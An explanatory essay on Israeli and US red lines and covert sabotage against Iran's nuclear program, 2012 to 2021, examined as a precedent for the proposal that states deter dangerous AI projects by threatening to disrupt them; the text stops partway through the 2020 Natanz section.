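# Red lines and military strikes against Iran's nuclear program as a test of threatened disruption

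## Deterrence by red line and the measurement of enrichment

Iran's nuclear program centers on enriching uranium, which yields fuel for power reactors and, carried further, the explosive material for a bomb. For years Iranian leaders denied wanting a bomb and cited Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against one. Israel and the United States doubted the denials, and for more than a decade both threatened to attack the program if it passed stated limits. They bombed it in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. These threats and attacks now interest some writers on artificial intelligence (AI), who propose that rival states restrain one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to disrupt them.

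### Threats, red lines and assurances

In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling supplied much of the vocabulary for studying threats. He used "coercion" to mean getting one's way through the opponent's decision. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) contrasts this with what Schelling called brute force, where the stronger side takes or destroys what it wants and the opponent's choice no longer matters. Threatening to bomb an enrichment plant is coercion, while bombing it is brute force with respect to that plant, though the attacker may also hope to influence what the owner does next.

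Coercion has two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep an adversary from starting something, and compellence is a threat meant to make it stop or undo something. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling distinguished them by who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road leaves the other driver to choose whether to collide. A driver who wants a parked car to move has to drive at it and convince its owner that he will not brake. Alexander Downes, whose review of five empirical studies Biddle cites, concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. Iran faced both forms. A warning not to enrich beyond some point is deterrence. The UN Security Council attempted compellence when it told Iran to stop enriching altogether, but Iran continued. In the Jerusalem Center's *Prime Minister Netanyahu’s Red Line on Iran*, the Israeli diplomat Dore Gold counts six resolutions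 making this demand from 2006 on.

A red line is a stated limit whose crossing is supposed to trigger a threatened response. President Barack Obama used the phrase in August 2012 when he warned the Syrian government against using chemical weapons. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, sets out three requirements for a red line: the adversary cannot do the feared thing without crossing it, and the deterrer can both monitor it and communicate it clearly. Few real lines meet all three. Schelling described a child who, told to stay out of the water, first dips his feet from the bank, then stands in the water, then wades, never taking a step big enough to punish. He called this method salami tactics. An enrichment program can advance in many similarly small steps, adding kilograms to its stockpile or percentage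 points to its enrichment level.

Threats also differ in what they would do to the adversary. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann separates deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response to the forbidden act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act likely to fail. Economic sanctions in response to enrichment are punishment, as an attack on Iran's oil terminals would be. Threatened disruption, a threat to damage the program itself, falls mainly under denial. It is an unusual form of denial because it involves attacking, whereas the usual examples, fortifications and missile defenses, take effect only after the other side moves. Punishment works if the harm outweighs the value of the act, but disruption must physically damage buildings, machines and material. If the target expects to rebuild within a year, the threat amounts to a year's delay.

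Every deterrent threat carries a promise, usually implied, that a state which holds back will not be attacked. This promise is called assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that he will not be shot for standing still. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, wrote that the pain has to appear contingent on the victim's behavior. Fuhrmann lists assurance as one of three requirements of deterrence, along with the capability to carry out a threat and some real chance of doing so, and observes that scholars often leave it unstated. Nuclear-armed states can mostly leave it unstated too, since hardly anyone expects an unprovoked nuclear attack in peacetime. A state with a half-built weapons option cannot take its safety for granted in the same way.

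Preemption means striking an enemy believed to be about to attack, while prevention means striking now to stop a rival from gaining a capability that would be dangerous later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither the Soviet Union nor China was about to attack. Writers often use the two words interchangeably, but an attack on an enrichment plant is nearly always prevention, which is hard to reconcile with an assurance that a program below the red line will not be attacked. As the target can also work out, a government that fears what a program may become has a reason to strike whether or not the program has crossed the line, and that reason is strongest while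 the program is still easy to destroy.

### Two meanings of threshold deterrence

"Threshold deterrence" can describe two nearly opposite policies. In the first, an outside power tries to deter a state from passing a set point in a technology program by threatening to respond if it does. Israel and the United States followed this first policy.

The second kind of deterrence, usually called latent deterrence, belongs to the state with the program. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) calls Iran a threshold state, meaning that it could produce a bomb fairly soon after deciding to, and notes that there is no agreement on where the threshold lies. According to Brewer, Iran halted a covert weapons program in 2003 and then pursued hedging, the deliberate development of an option to build a bomb without building one. A state in that position may hope that its enemies will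 leave it alone for fear of pushing it to build one. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said in 2004 that a smart state would develop only the capability, "and that is the best deterrence" (quoted in War on the Rocks).

Fuhrmann describes three ways a state might use its ability to build nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It can threaten to build them if attacked, as a Yugoslav general did in 1977 when he said that whether his country made an atomic bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia." It can make an attacker fear that it will assemble a bomb during a war and retaliate months later; Fuhrmann's example is Japan. Or it can leave others unsure whether it already has a bomb, a possibility that worried American commanders before the ground war against Iraq in 1991. Brewer finds that Iran tried the first approach between 2023 and 2025.

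Scholars disagree about whether latent deterrence is worth much. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that states with the capability were less likely to be targeted in disputes. Kenneth Waltz, who thought actual nuclear arsenals were stabilizing, called virtual ones "at best a shaky deterrent." Tristan Volpe argues that a program can advance too far for its owner's good, because as the threat to build a bomb becomes easier to believe, the promise not to build one becomes harder to believe. Iran had to persuade its enemies that it would stay short of a weapon if they left it alone, and they also had to persuade Iran that they would leave it alone if it did. Each addition to Iran's uranium stock in theory strengthened its latent deterrence, but also brought it closer to an enemy's red line.

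### Enrichment levels and breakout time

Where to put a red line depends on what outsiders can measure, and in Iran's case that has mostly meant enrichment. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent of the isotope U-235, the kind that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. The enrichment level is the share of U-235 after processing in centrifuges. Four levels recur in the Iranian story:

- 3.67 percent is the ceiling that Iran accepted in its 2015 agreement with six world powers, and is in the range of fuel for power reactors.
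- 20 percent is the level that Iran said it needed for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes.
- 60 percent is short of the usual weapons standard, though Brewer notes that Iran could use such material directly in a crude nuclear device.
- About 90 percent is what analysts call weapons-grade.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is done by the time it reaches 20 percent, even though 20 is less than a quarter of 90. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them U-235, and loses none of the seven, it must remove about 810 of the other atoms to reach 3.67 percent. It must then remove about 155 more to reach 20 percent, about 23 more to reach 60 percent, and about four more to reach 90 percent. The work is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but each step likewise takes less work than the one before. According to Gold,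 70 percent of the effort is complete at the 3.5 percent level and 90 percent at the 20 percent level.

A government that holds a stock of uranium enriched to a higher level has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb's worth of material, and how fast it can do the rest depends on its centrifuges. Breakout time is the estimated time it would need, given its stock and centrifuges, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The IAEA defines enough as 25 kilograms of U-235, which corresponds to somewhat more than 25 kilograms of weapons-grade metal.

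In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (March 2015), Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, calculated how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Starting from natural uranium, this takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work. Iran's basic centrifuge performed at best about one unit a year, so 9,000 of them would need a little over half a year. Starting with uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent would shorten that time considerably.

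| Basic centrifuges running | Starting from natural uranium | Starting with a stock at 3.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 6 to 7 months | 3 months |
| 18,000 | about 3 months | 4 to 6 weeks |
| 6,500 | about 9 months | 7 to 8 months, if the stock is cut to 500 kg |

The first two rows assume the seven to eight tons that Iran then held. Cutting the stock has a limited effect if the machines stay, because a plant can start again from natural uranium. The 2015 agreement therefore limited the enrichment level, the stock and the number of machines. The Obama administration put the resulting breakout time at about twelve months, up from two to three months before the interim deal of 2013. According to Brewer, breakout time had fallen to weeks by October 2023, and Scientific American's *Could Iran Have Been Close to Making a Nuclear Weapon?* suggested that it may have been days when Israel struck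 in June 2025.

Breakout estimates are less certain than they look. Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson, in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), explain that the estimates depend on assumptions about how quickly operators could rearrange the centrifuges, how many would break, how much material would be wasted, and how well newer models perform, for which there is little public data. Many estimates also assume the worst case. Their main objection is that breakout time measures capacity but not intent. Between May 2019 and mid-2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to somewhere between three and six months, but they saw no sign that its leaders had moved closer to deciding to build a bomb. Iran was announcing its steps to inspectors in advance to press for sanctions relief. A red line based on breakout time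 would have treated this bargaining as a move toward a bomb.

### Weaponization

Breakout time also excludes weaponization, the design and assembly work of turning the enriched gas into metal, building an explosive device around it and, for most military purposes, fitting the device to a missile. Former US officials have said this might take Iran about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 gave six months for the material and about two years for the bomb. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* records the same range of opinion, from two years to the view that Iran may already have done most of the work. The claim, common in 2012, that uranium enriched to 20 percent is "90 percent of the way" to a bomb is therefore wrong about the bomb, though roughly right about the material. A single untested device would also give Iran little security, so a serious attempt would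 probably aim for several and take longer.

Enrichment needs large halls full of machines, while weaponization can happen in small workshops and much of the design work needs no uranium. Gold reports that Israel tied its 2012 red line to enrichment for this reason. US Defense Secretary Robert Gates had raised the difficulty of detecting weaponization the year before, asking, if Iran's policy was to go to the threshold and stop, "how do you tell that they have not assembled?" Knowledge of weaponization work came largely from intelligence agencies. Until mid-2024, US agencies judged that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device.

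Drawing a red line at an activity that others can observe, such as uranium enrichment, has two drawbacks. Enrichment has civilian uses and comes well before building a weapon, so a state can cross the line without having decided to build one. A state can also stay within the limit while working on parts of a weapons program that nobody is monitoring.

### What inspectors count and what they cannot see

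The IAEA is the UN body that inspects declared nuclear sites and accounts for their material. It carries out these checks, known as safeguards, under agreements with individual states. For comprehensive agreements, the type Iran has, the IAEA's safeguards glossary sets three aims: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else in the country. The glossary states that absolute assurance is impossible. It also lists deterrence as an objective, on the reasoning that a state will hesitate if the risk of early detection is high.

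Inspectors weigh and sample material, compare the results with the state's own accounts, and rely on equipment while they are away. Around 2020, 24,800 seals and 1,563 surveillance cameras were in place worldwide, according to the American Nuclear Society. Much of this equipment helps maintain what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where declared material is. Whitlock gives the example of Canadian-designed power reactors, where unattended monitors count fuel bundles as they pass through an area that inspectors cannot enter. A gap in such a record is hard to repair later, as inspectors found in Iran after the strikes of June 2025.

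According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, by May 2025 the agency could verify enriched uranium even at declared plants only after Iran had taken it out of the process. It depended on Iranian figures for what was still inside.

Heinonen sorted the ways of cheating by how long they would take to discover. If Iran enriched openly beyond its limits, inspectors would know within about two weeks, and the agency's governing board would need another week or two to act. If Iran tried to hide the work at a declared site, laboratory results from dust and surface samples would take at least two months, and confirming them would take another month. He estimated that this might leave other governments three or four months to respond. He called two other routes "creep-out" and "sneak-out." In creep-out, the permitted stock grows slowly without ever presenting a clear violation, much as Schelling's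 child, told to stay out of the water, goes in by degrees. Sneak-out, the use of secret plants, worried Heinonen most, because Iran had never let the agency verify that its declarations were complete. Outsiders had also been slow to detect centrifuge work in Russia, Iraq and Libya, and a reactor in Syria had surprised them.

A year of breakout time therefore always meant less than a year of warning, because detecting a breakout and arguing about it take time. A deterrer needs enough time left after both to mount an attack.

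### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the questions for each episode

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that great powers can deter one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because each must expect its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could range from covert tampering, which they liken to the Stuxnet computer worm aimed at Iran's enrichment program, to strikes on datacenters. One red line Hendrycks has suggested is "intelligence recursion," the point at which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers.

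Governments have tried something similar with Iran, setting a limit on its nuclear program and threatening to wreck the program. MIRI tests MAIM against seven conditions. Three are its conditions for red lines, and the other four are whether the deterrer is able to act, whether it is willing to, whether the threatened harm outweighs what the target stands to gain, and whether the target responds to incentives. Assurance is not among the seven, although Fuhrmann treats it as a requirement and what happened in Iran depended on it at several points. Together, the two accounts suggest four questions to ask about each episode.

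1. Could outsiders see the crossing, and see it early enough to act?
2. Did Iran's leaders believe the threat? Deterrence happens in the mind of the party deterred, so the evidence here is always indirect, and a state that held back may never have meant to go further.
3. Could the attack succeed, in the sense of stopping the program for longer than it would take to rebuild?
4. When Iran did hold back, was it any safer for having done so?

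## The Israeli red line of 2012

Israel stated its clearest red line on 27 September 2012, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a cartoon drawing of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a line across it with a red marker. In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York* (2012), he divided the enrichment needed for a bomb into low, medium and high stages, which correspond to uranium enriched to about 3.5, 20 and 90 percent. He said Iran had finished the first stage and was well into the second. He put his line just before the end of the second stage, when Iran would have enough 20 percent uranium to make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material within months or weeks. He said that at current rates Iran would reach that point "by next spring, at most by next summer."

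Netanyahu set his red line at enrichment because Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, and nobody could count on finding it. He called the enrichment plants "the only nuclear installations that we can definitely see and credibly target." This claim fits badly with his own example of an intelligence failure, the Fordow enrichment plant near Qom. He said intelligence agencies had failed for more than two years to notice that Iran was building the huge plant under a mountain.

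Netanyahu presented the line as a way to avoid war. He said the United States had drawn a line over the Strait of Hormuz earlier in 2012 and Iran had dropped its threat to close the strait. He never said outright that Israel would attack if Iran crossed his line. But according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Netanyahu*, a Reuters report from the day of the speech, no senior Israeli official had come closer to saying publicly what could trigger a strike.

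BICOM, a British group that publishes briefings on Israel, read the speech as implying that Israel would leave Iran alone if it stopped enriching to 20 percent, shipped the material abroad or turned it into reactor fuel, even if low-level enrichment continued. But Netanyahu also said that he wanted time for sanctions and diplomacy to make Iran dismantle its weapons program completely, and covert sabotage such as the Stuxnet worm had begun before Iran reached any stated limit. So staying below the line would at most spare Iran an air attack.

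### From 91 kilograms to 250

Netanyahu gave no figure in kilograms in the speech, but he said his facts came from public IAEA reports, and journalists did the calculation the same day. The latest report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2012), put the stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent at 91.4 kilograms in August. Iran had produced 43.8 kilograms in the previous three months, or about 15 a month. Reuters cited experts who thought a bomb would take 200 to 250 kilograms, and BICOM used 225. At that rate from mid-August, Iran would pass 200 kilograms in late March 2013, 225 in mid-May and 250 in early July, all within Netanyahu's "spring or summer".

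These weights refer to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges, and fluorine makes up about a third of it. At 20 percent enrichment, 200 kilograms of the gas contains about 27 kilograms of U-235, and 250 kilograms contains about 34. Since the IAEA counts 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb, both estimates leave some margin for losses in further enrichment.

Iran stayed below 250 kilograms because it kept converting part of the gas into uranium oxide, a powder it used to make fuel for the research reactor in Tehran. Centrifuges cannot use the powder unless it is turned back into gas, so most analysts left it out of the count. The table tracks the stock for a year. Its figures come from the IAEA for August 2012, Hibbs's *Reconverting Iran's U3O8 to UF6* (2013) for February 2013, the Arms Control Association's *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013), and the IAEA's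 August 2013 report to its board. The last column is the difference between what Iran produced and what it added to its stock of gas.

| Report | 20 percent gas produced since 2010 (kg) | Still held as gas (kg) | Taken out since the previous row (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189.4 | 91.4 | |
| February 2013 | 280 | 167 | about 15 |
| May 2013 | 324 | 182 | about 29 |
| August 2013 | 372.5 | 185.8 | about 45 |

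Iran never slowed production, making 183 kilograms in the twelve months, at almost exactly the rate that Netanyahu's forecast assumed. If it had converted nothing after August 2012, it would have held about 226 kilograms of gas by May 2013 and about 275 by August. Instead, as the stock approached 200 kilograms, Iran took out a growing share of what it produced, from about a sixth in the first six months to two-thirds in the next three and more than nine-tenths in the three after that.

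The line did not limit centrifuges, and Iran added thousands of them. Between the two Augusts, the number installed at its main plant at Natanz rose from about 9,400 to more than 16,400, including 1,008 of a newer model, and the number at Fordow rose from about 2,100 to 2,710. At the end of that year Iran was running 54 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in the main plant at Natanz and four at Fordow, the same numbers as at the start. The idle machines added nothing to the stock that Netanyahu's line limited, but they would have shortened the time needed for a breakout if Iran had switched them on.

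### The dispute of April 2013

In April 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, told a conference in Tel Aviv that Iran had already crossed the line. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran crossing red line with yellowcake* (2013) reports that he counted oxide powder as well as gas. Iran held 170 kilograms as gas and had converted another 110. About 30 of the 110 had become reactor fuel, but the other 80 were still oxide powder, which Iran could turn back into gas, for a total of 250 kilograms.

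Yadlin soon softened his claim. According to The Jerusalem Post's conference report, *Yadlin*, he clarified that at its current rate Iran would cross the line "in a clear manner" toward the end of the year. Netanyahu replied the following week that Iran "has yet to cross the red line," according to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn't Crossed Israel's Nuclear Red Line*. He had already told the BBC that a bomb took 250 kilograms and that Iran had gone from 110 to roughly 170, a count that includes only the gas.

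The disagreement was about how long reconversion would take and whether anyone would notice. Yadlin first estimated less than a week, then one to two weeks, which Hibbs thought more realistic. Hibbs added that the oxide was under IAEA safeguards and probably under seal, and that if Iran told the agency it meant to break the seals, a crisis would follow at once. Conversion therefore gave outsiders only weeks of extra warning. It was a matter of judgment whether that was enough to leave the powder out of the count, and Netanyahu had not settled it in his speech.

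Netanyahu also had a political reason to count only the gas. On the day of the speech, PBS NewsHour's *Netanyahu Raises With 'Red Line'; Obama Still Keeping Cards Close* (2012) predicted that if Iran kept to his timetable and the American president did not act, Netanyahu would have to carry out his threat or "very publicly back down." Accepting Yadlin's count would have forced that choice on him in April. A government that draws a precise line commits itself, so it has an interest in finding that nobody has crossed it.

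Israel National News reported that Yadlin also objected to the line itself because it "enables Iran to build a wide nuclear infrastructure without crossing the line." The centrifuge figures for that year support his objection.

### The American line and the zone of immunity

The powder mattered less under the American policy, because President Obama had set his red line at a much later stage. Hymans and Gratias (2013), in the *Nonproliferation Review*, contrast his position that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon with Netanyahu's that it must not have the capability to make one. *Hot Debate Over Red Lines*, published by JINSA, a Washington think tank close to Israel, argued that Washington did have a red line, though press accounts often said it had none, and that Israel disliked where the line lay and doubted that Obama would enforce it.

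Netanyahu spent weeks urging Obama to set a limit on enrichment, and Obama refused in an hour-long telephone call about two weeks before the speech. His advisers thought that such a line would commit the United States to war at a time of Iran's choosing. One official told PBS that the Iranians would also know "they can go right up to it without any risk at all." Over the following year, Iran's gas stock climbed steadily and then leveled off below 200 kilograms, which looks much like what this official expected. But the American line depended on detecting a decision to build a bomb or the weaponization work that followed, and Netanyahu doubted that anyone would detect either in time.

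The two governments differed partly because they had different weapons. In November 2011 the Israeli defense minister, Ehud Barak, began warning that Iran's program would enter a "zone of immunity" in less than a year, "probably three-quarters," meaning that Iran would have dispersed and fortified its plants so well that an Israeli attack could no longer do serious damage. The United States could wait longer because it had heavier bombs and the aircraft to carry them. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) recounts that US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye," while American forces could "deliver the knockout punch."

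A line drawn on this basis depends as much on the attacker as on the target. Netanyahu told the UN that the relevant question was not when Iran would get the bomb but at what stage others could no longer stop it. Iran could bring that moment closer by building deeper underground, without enriching any more uranium, and the change would not appear in figures for its stockpile. Barak's nine months ended in August 2012. Israel did not attack, and in September Netanyahu moved the critical date to the spring or summer of 2013.

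Israel also used the immunity argument to pressure Washington. *Restraining an Ally*, which draws on interviews with former Israeli and American officials, argues that Netanyahu and Barak created a war scare to extract a firm American promise to use force. Obama was facing an election and already had troops at war in Afghanistan. His officials feared that Israel would strike alone and leave the United States to finish the job. Daniel Shapiro, the US ambassador at the time, thought that Israel could attack with no more than an hour or two of notice. Barak later recalled that in the summer of 2012 a confidant of Netanyahu had sounded him out about striking two weeks before the American election, when Obama would find it hard to object.

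The Americans clearly took the threat seriously, but it is harder to tell whether Iran's leaders did. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said a few days before the speech that he did not, though he had good reason to say so in public even if he did. He could also read that former Israeli security chiefs and some of Netanyahu's own ministers opposed attacking alone, and that Israel's ability to destroy underground plants was limited.

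### Why Iran stayed below the line

Some observers credited the red line. Iran Times noted that many analysts had laughed at it, but that Iran seemed to have taken it seriously. Iran kept enriching at the same speed, the paper pointed out, but converted enough of the uranium to stay well under 250 kilograms. A Washington Post editorial argued that Obama should thank Netanyahu for showing that clear red lines can make room for diplomacy.

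Iran began converting 20 percent gas to oxide on 17 December 2011, nine months before the speech, and by August 2012 it had put more than half of its output into conversion. Collina and Kimball (2012) observed in *The August 2012 IAEA Report on Iran* that the available stock had hardly changed since May. The speech cannot have caused the earlier conversion or its effect on the stock. In the months just after the speech, Iran converted less than before and the stock nearly doubled. Iran also had a civilian use for the oxide, and the IAEA reported that fuel made from it was in the Tehran reactor by June 2012.

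Fear of attack could still explain why Iran began conversion before the speech, because Israel's threats also began earlier. Barak was speaking of a zone of immunity a month before conversion started. The speech, or the attention it drew to 250 kilograms, remains a good explanation for the rise in conversion the following spring, just as the stock approached that figure. Neither the reactor's need for fuel nor the sanctions obviously explains that timing. By the summer, the prospect of new talks was another possible reason, because Iranians had elected Hassan Rouhani, a relative moderate, as president in June. Diplomats quoted in The Express Tribune in August thought Iran might have stepped up conversion in recent months.

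Sanctions gave Iran a reason to want a settlement. Netanyahu acknowledged in his speech that they had cut Iran's oil exports and hit its economy hard but had not stopped the program. Allison (2012), in *Red Lines in the Sand*, considered this pressure as important as a credible military threat. He thought the missing element was terms that an Iranian government could plausibly accept.

The sanctions are difficult to separate from the threat. The harshest measures were an oil embargo and sanctions on Iran's central bank, which the US Treasury had long held in reserve. *Restraining an Ally* attributes the decision to use them at least partly to Israeli influence. If that is right, Israel's threat may have affected Iran mainly by frightening the United States into applying economic pressure. A threat can work this way even when its target doubts an attack will come, but only if the threatening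 state has a powerful ally with much to lose.

The diplomacy began before Israel drew its red line. Oman had been trying to connect Washington and Tehran for years, and Senator John Kerry sent messages through it in 2011 and early 2012. Israel discovered the contacts and leaked them to its press. A permanent direct channel opened in Oman in March 2013, before Rouhani's election, and in November Iran and six powers reached an interim agreement. Iran froze much of its program while the parties negotiated a longer deal, and agreed to dilute or convert its whole stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, in return for limited sanctions relief.

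The agreement required much more of Iran than the red line had. Iran's stock had kept rising slowly, reaching 209.1 kilograms in January 2014, within the range experts had given for a bomb. World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* (2014) reported from the IAEA's findings that the stock was gone by July. The red line probably helps to explain why Iran held the stock down in 2013, but it cannot explain why Iran gave the stock up, since Netanyahu's line would have let Iran keep nearly all of it.

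The agreement did not remove the oxide powder, however. In *Iran's Near 20 Percent Stock*, the Institute for Science and International Security calculated in 2014 that Iran still had enough for one bomb if it converted the powder back into gas and enriched it further. The institute expected this conversion to take months, far longer than Yadlin had claimed, but it wanted any lasting agreement to reduce this stock as well.

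## Covert sabotage of the program, 2007 to 2021

Covert sabotage of Iran's nuclear program began years before Netanyahu drew his red line at the UN. Assassins killed Iranian scientists, a computer worm apparently destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, and explosions in 2020 and 2021 destroyed parts of Iran's main enrichment site. Sabotage costs far less than an air campaign and is less likely to start a war. But saboteurs who stay hidden cannot easily tell their target what to stop doing, and a target that recovers may be harder to hit again.

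### Stuxnet and the centrifuge counts

Stuxnet was malicious software that reached the control systems of the enrichment plant at Natanz and made centrifuges break while showing the operators normal readings. A security company found it in 2010. According to journalists' accounts collected in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), the United States and Israel did most of the work on it, in an operation called Olympic Games. Israel was pressing for an attack on Natanz, and President George W. Bush could either support an Israeli strike or continue with diplomacy that might not reassure Israel. He told his staff that he needed a third option. Neither government has officially admitted its part.

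The best public evidence of the damage is in the IAEA's quarterly reports, which recorded how many centrifuges were installed and how many were running. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, followed these counts through one block of 18 cascades, each with 164 machines. Twelve of the cascades were enriching in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By the end of January 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. Albright and his colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692. Up to 10 percent of Iran's basic centrifuges break in a year, but here more than a year's worth of failures had apparently come within months. Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack*, reported that the agency's cameras also recorded workers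 hauling away crates of broken equipment.

Albright and colleagues were less sure of the cause. Bad parts or poor assembly could have caused the same failures, though it was not obvious that they would do so this long after the machines began running. Nobody outside Iran could confirm that the plant used the equipment the software targeted. President Ahmadinejad admitted only to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges."

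In early 2010, US officials said that technical problems at Natanz had left Iran three to five years from a weapon, and the press later credited the worm. Jones (2011), in *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, used IAEA reports to calculate how much uranium the plant had produced. The table compares his output figures with the number of cascades enriching uranium, taken from his paper and from Albright and colleagues.

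| Date of count | Cascades enriching | Output in the preceding months (kg of uranium at 3.5 percent, per month) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 30 | 53 |
| August 2009 | 28 | 57 |
| November 2009 | 24 | 57 |
| January 2010 | 23 | 78 |
| May 2010 | 24 | 81 |
| August 2010 | 23 | 80 |
| November 2010 | 29 | 91 |

Output rose by about 45 percent even though at least a fifth of the cascades were idle, because each working machine produced about 75 percent more. Jones calculated that even if output had fallen in proportion to the number of machines, Iran would have lost about four months' production over 18 months.

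Output rose, but it might have risen more without the attack. If the 30 cascades of May 2009 had all been running at 2010 efficiency, they would have made roughly 100 kilograms a month instead of 80. Over the roughly nine months when the fewest cascades were running, the difference is about 200 kilograms, or two and a half months of output. This estimate assumes that the worm idled every missing cascade and that Iran would have added no others, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

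Scholars disagree mostly about which of these comparisons to make. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) compared the plant's performance with its own earlier record. She relied on the agency's physical inventories, found that performance had improved every year, and called the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She allowed that growth might otherwise have been faster, in a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* Albright and colleagues gave more weight to the expansion that had not happened. Yet they agreed, in a February 2011 update quoted by Iran Times, that the worm did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, working from the same inspection reports and the Albright group's analyses, put the effect at no more than "a temporary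 slow-down in the enrichment rate itself," in a line quoted by the Cato Institute. None of the three found a delay close to the years that officials had described.

Albright's group argued that losing 1,000 centrifuges could have a longer effect because Iran depended on smuggled materials and, by their estimate, could build only 12,000 to 15,000 of its basic model in all. Iran had exceeded that estimate by August 2013, with more than 18,000 installed. The plant had nearly regained its earlier number of working cascades by November 2010, about a year after the breakages. Albright and Stricker judged in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had largely recovered, though the attack might have delayed the expansion of Natanz and the introduction of newer machines.

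Barzashka also thought the attack was badly timed. A delay of a few months would have been valuable if Iran had been racing to make weapons-grade uranium, but in 2009 it was not. Saving such a weapon for a race is hard because the plant's controls were not connected to the internet, and Albright and colleagues thought the malware might have needed months to reach them. Lennart Maschmeyer, whom Aanonsen discusses, argues more generally that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control, so gaining more of one tends to mean losing some of the others. A government that wants to respond to a crossed red line within weeks needs all three.

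### The killings of scientists

Reports of violent deaths among Iranian nuclear scientists go back to 2007, but the best-known series ran from January 2010 to January 2012. RFE/RL's *Assassinations In Iran Attributed To Israel* lists four killings in that period. Bombs killed Masoud Ali Mohammadi in January 2010, Majid Shahriari that November and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in January 2012, and attackers shot Dariush Rezaeinejad in July 2011. Iran blamed Israel and the United States, and both denied it, according to Middle East Eye's *Five scientists in 10 years*. The National Interest's *How Israel Tried to Destroy Iran's Nuclear Program* notes, however, that Israeli government accounts on social media declined to condemn the killings, whoever was responsible. Tobey (2020) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the news reports were murky, incomplete and in some cases probably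 wrong.

Inspectors can count centrifuges but not lost expertise, so estimates of how long the killings delayed the program are mostly guesswork. The enrichment figures show no sign of a delay. According to the American Nuclear Society, Roshan was a middle-ranking manager who bought materials for the enrichment program. Iran could presumably replace him. Fereydoun Abbasi, who was wounded by a second bomb on the day Shahriari died, was running Iran's atomic energy organization by the time Roshan died.

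Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was a more important target because he had been a leading figure in Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Attackers shot and killed him in his car on 27 November 2020, and Iran again blamed Israel. When the *Bulletin* republished Tobey's article, it noted a *Washington Post* report that his death would have little effect on the current program. This is plausible, because he knew most about weaponization, and US agencies believed that Iran had put that work aside. His death might have mattered more if Iran had later tried to build a bomb.

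Within days of the killing, Iran's parliament passed a law, already in draft, that ordered enrichment to 20 percent and reduced inspectors' access unless sanctions were eased. Iran began enriching to that level in January 2021 and cut back access in February. The attack was intended to slow Iran's path to a bomb, but it helped those in Tehran who wanted more enrichment and less inspection. How much it helped them is hard to say, because the bill was drafted before the killing.

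### The Natanz explosions and the move to 60 percent

On 2 July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked much of a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Iranian officials called it sabotage and conceded that it would slow production of them. Suspicion fell on Israel, which did not claim the attack. The building held no working cascades, so the loss did not show in the enrichment figures. The length of the delay is uncertain. Iran announced that it would build the replacement inside a nearby mountain, and by October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had confirmed that construction had begun.

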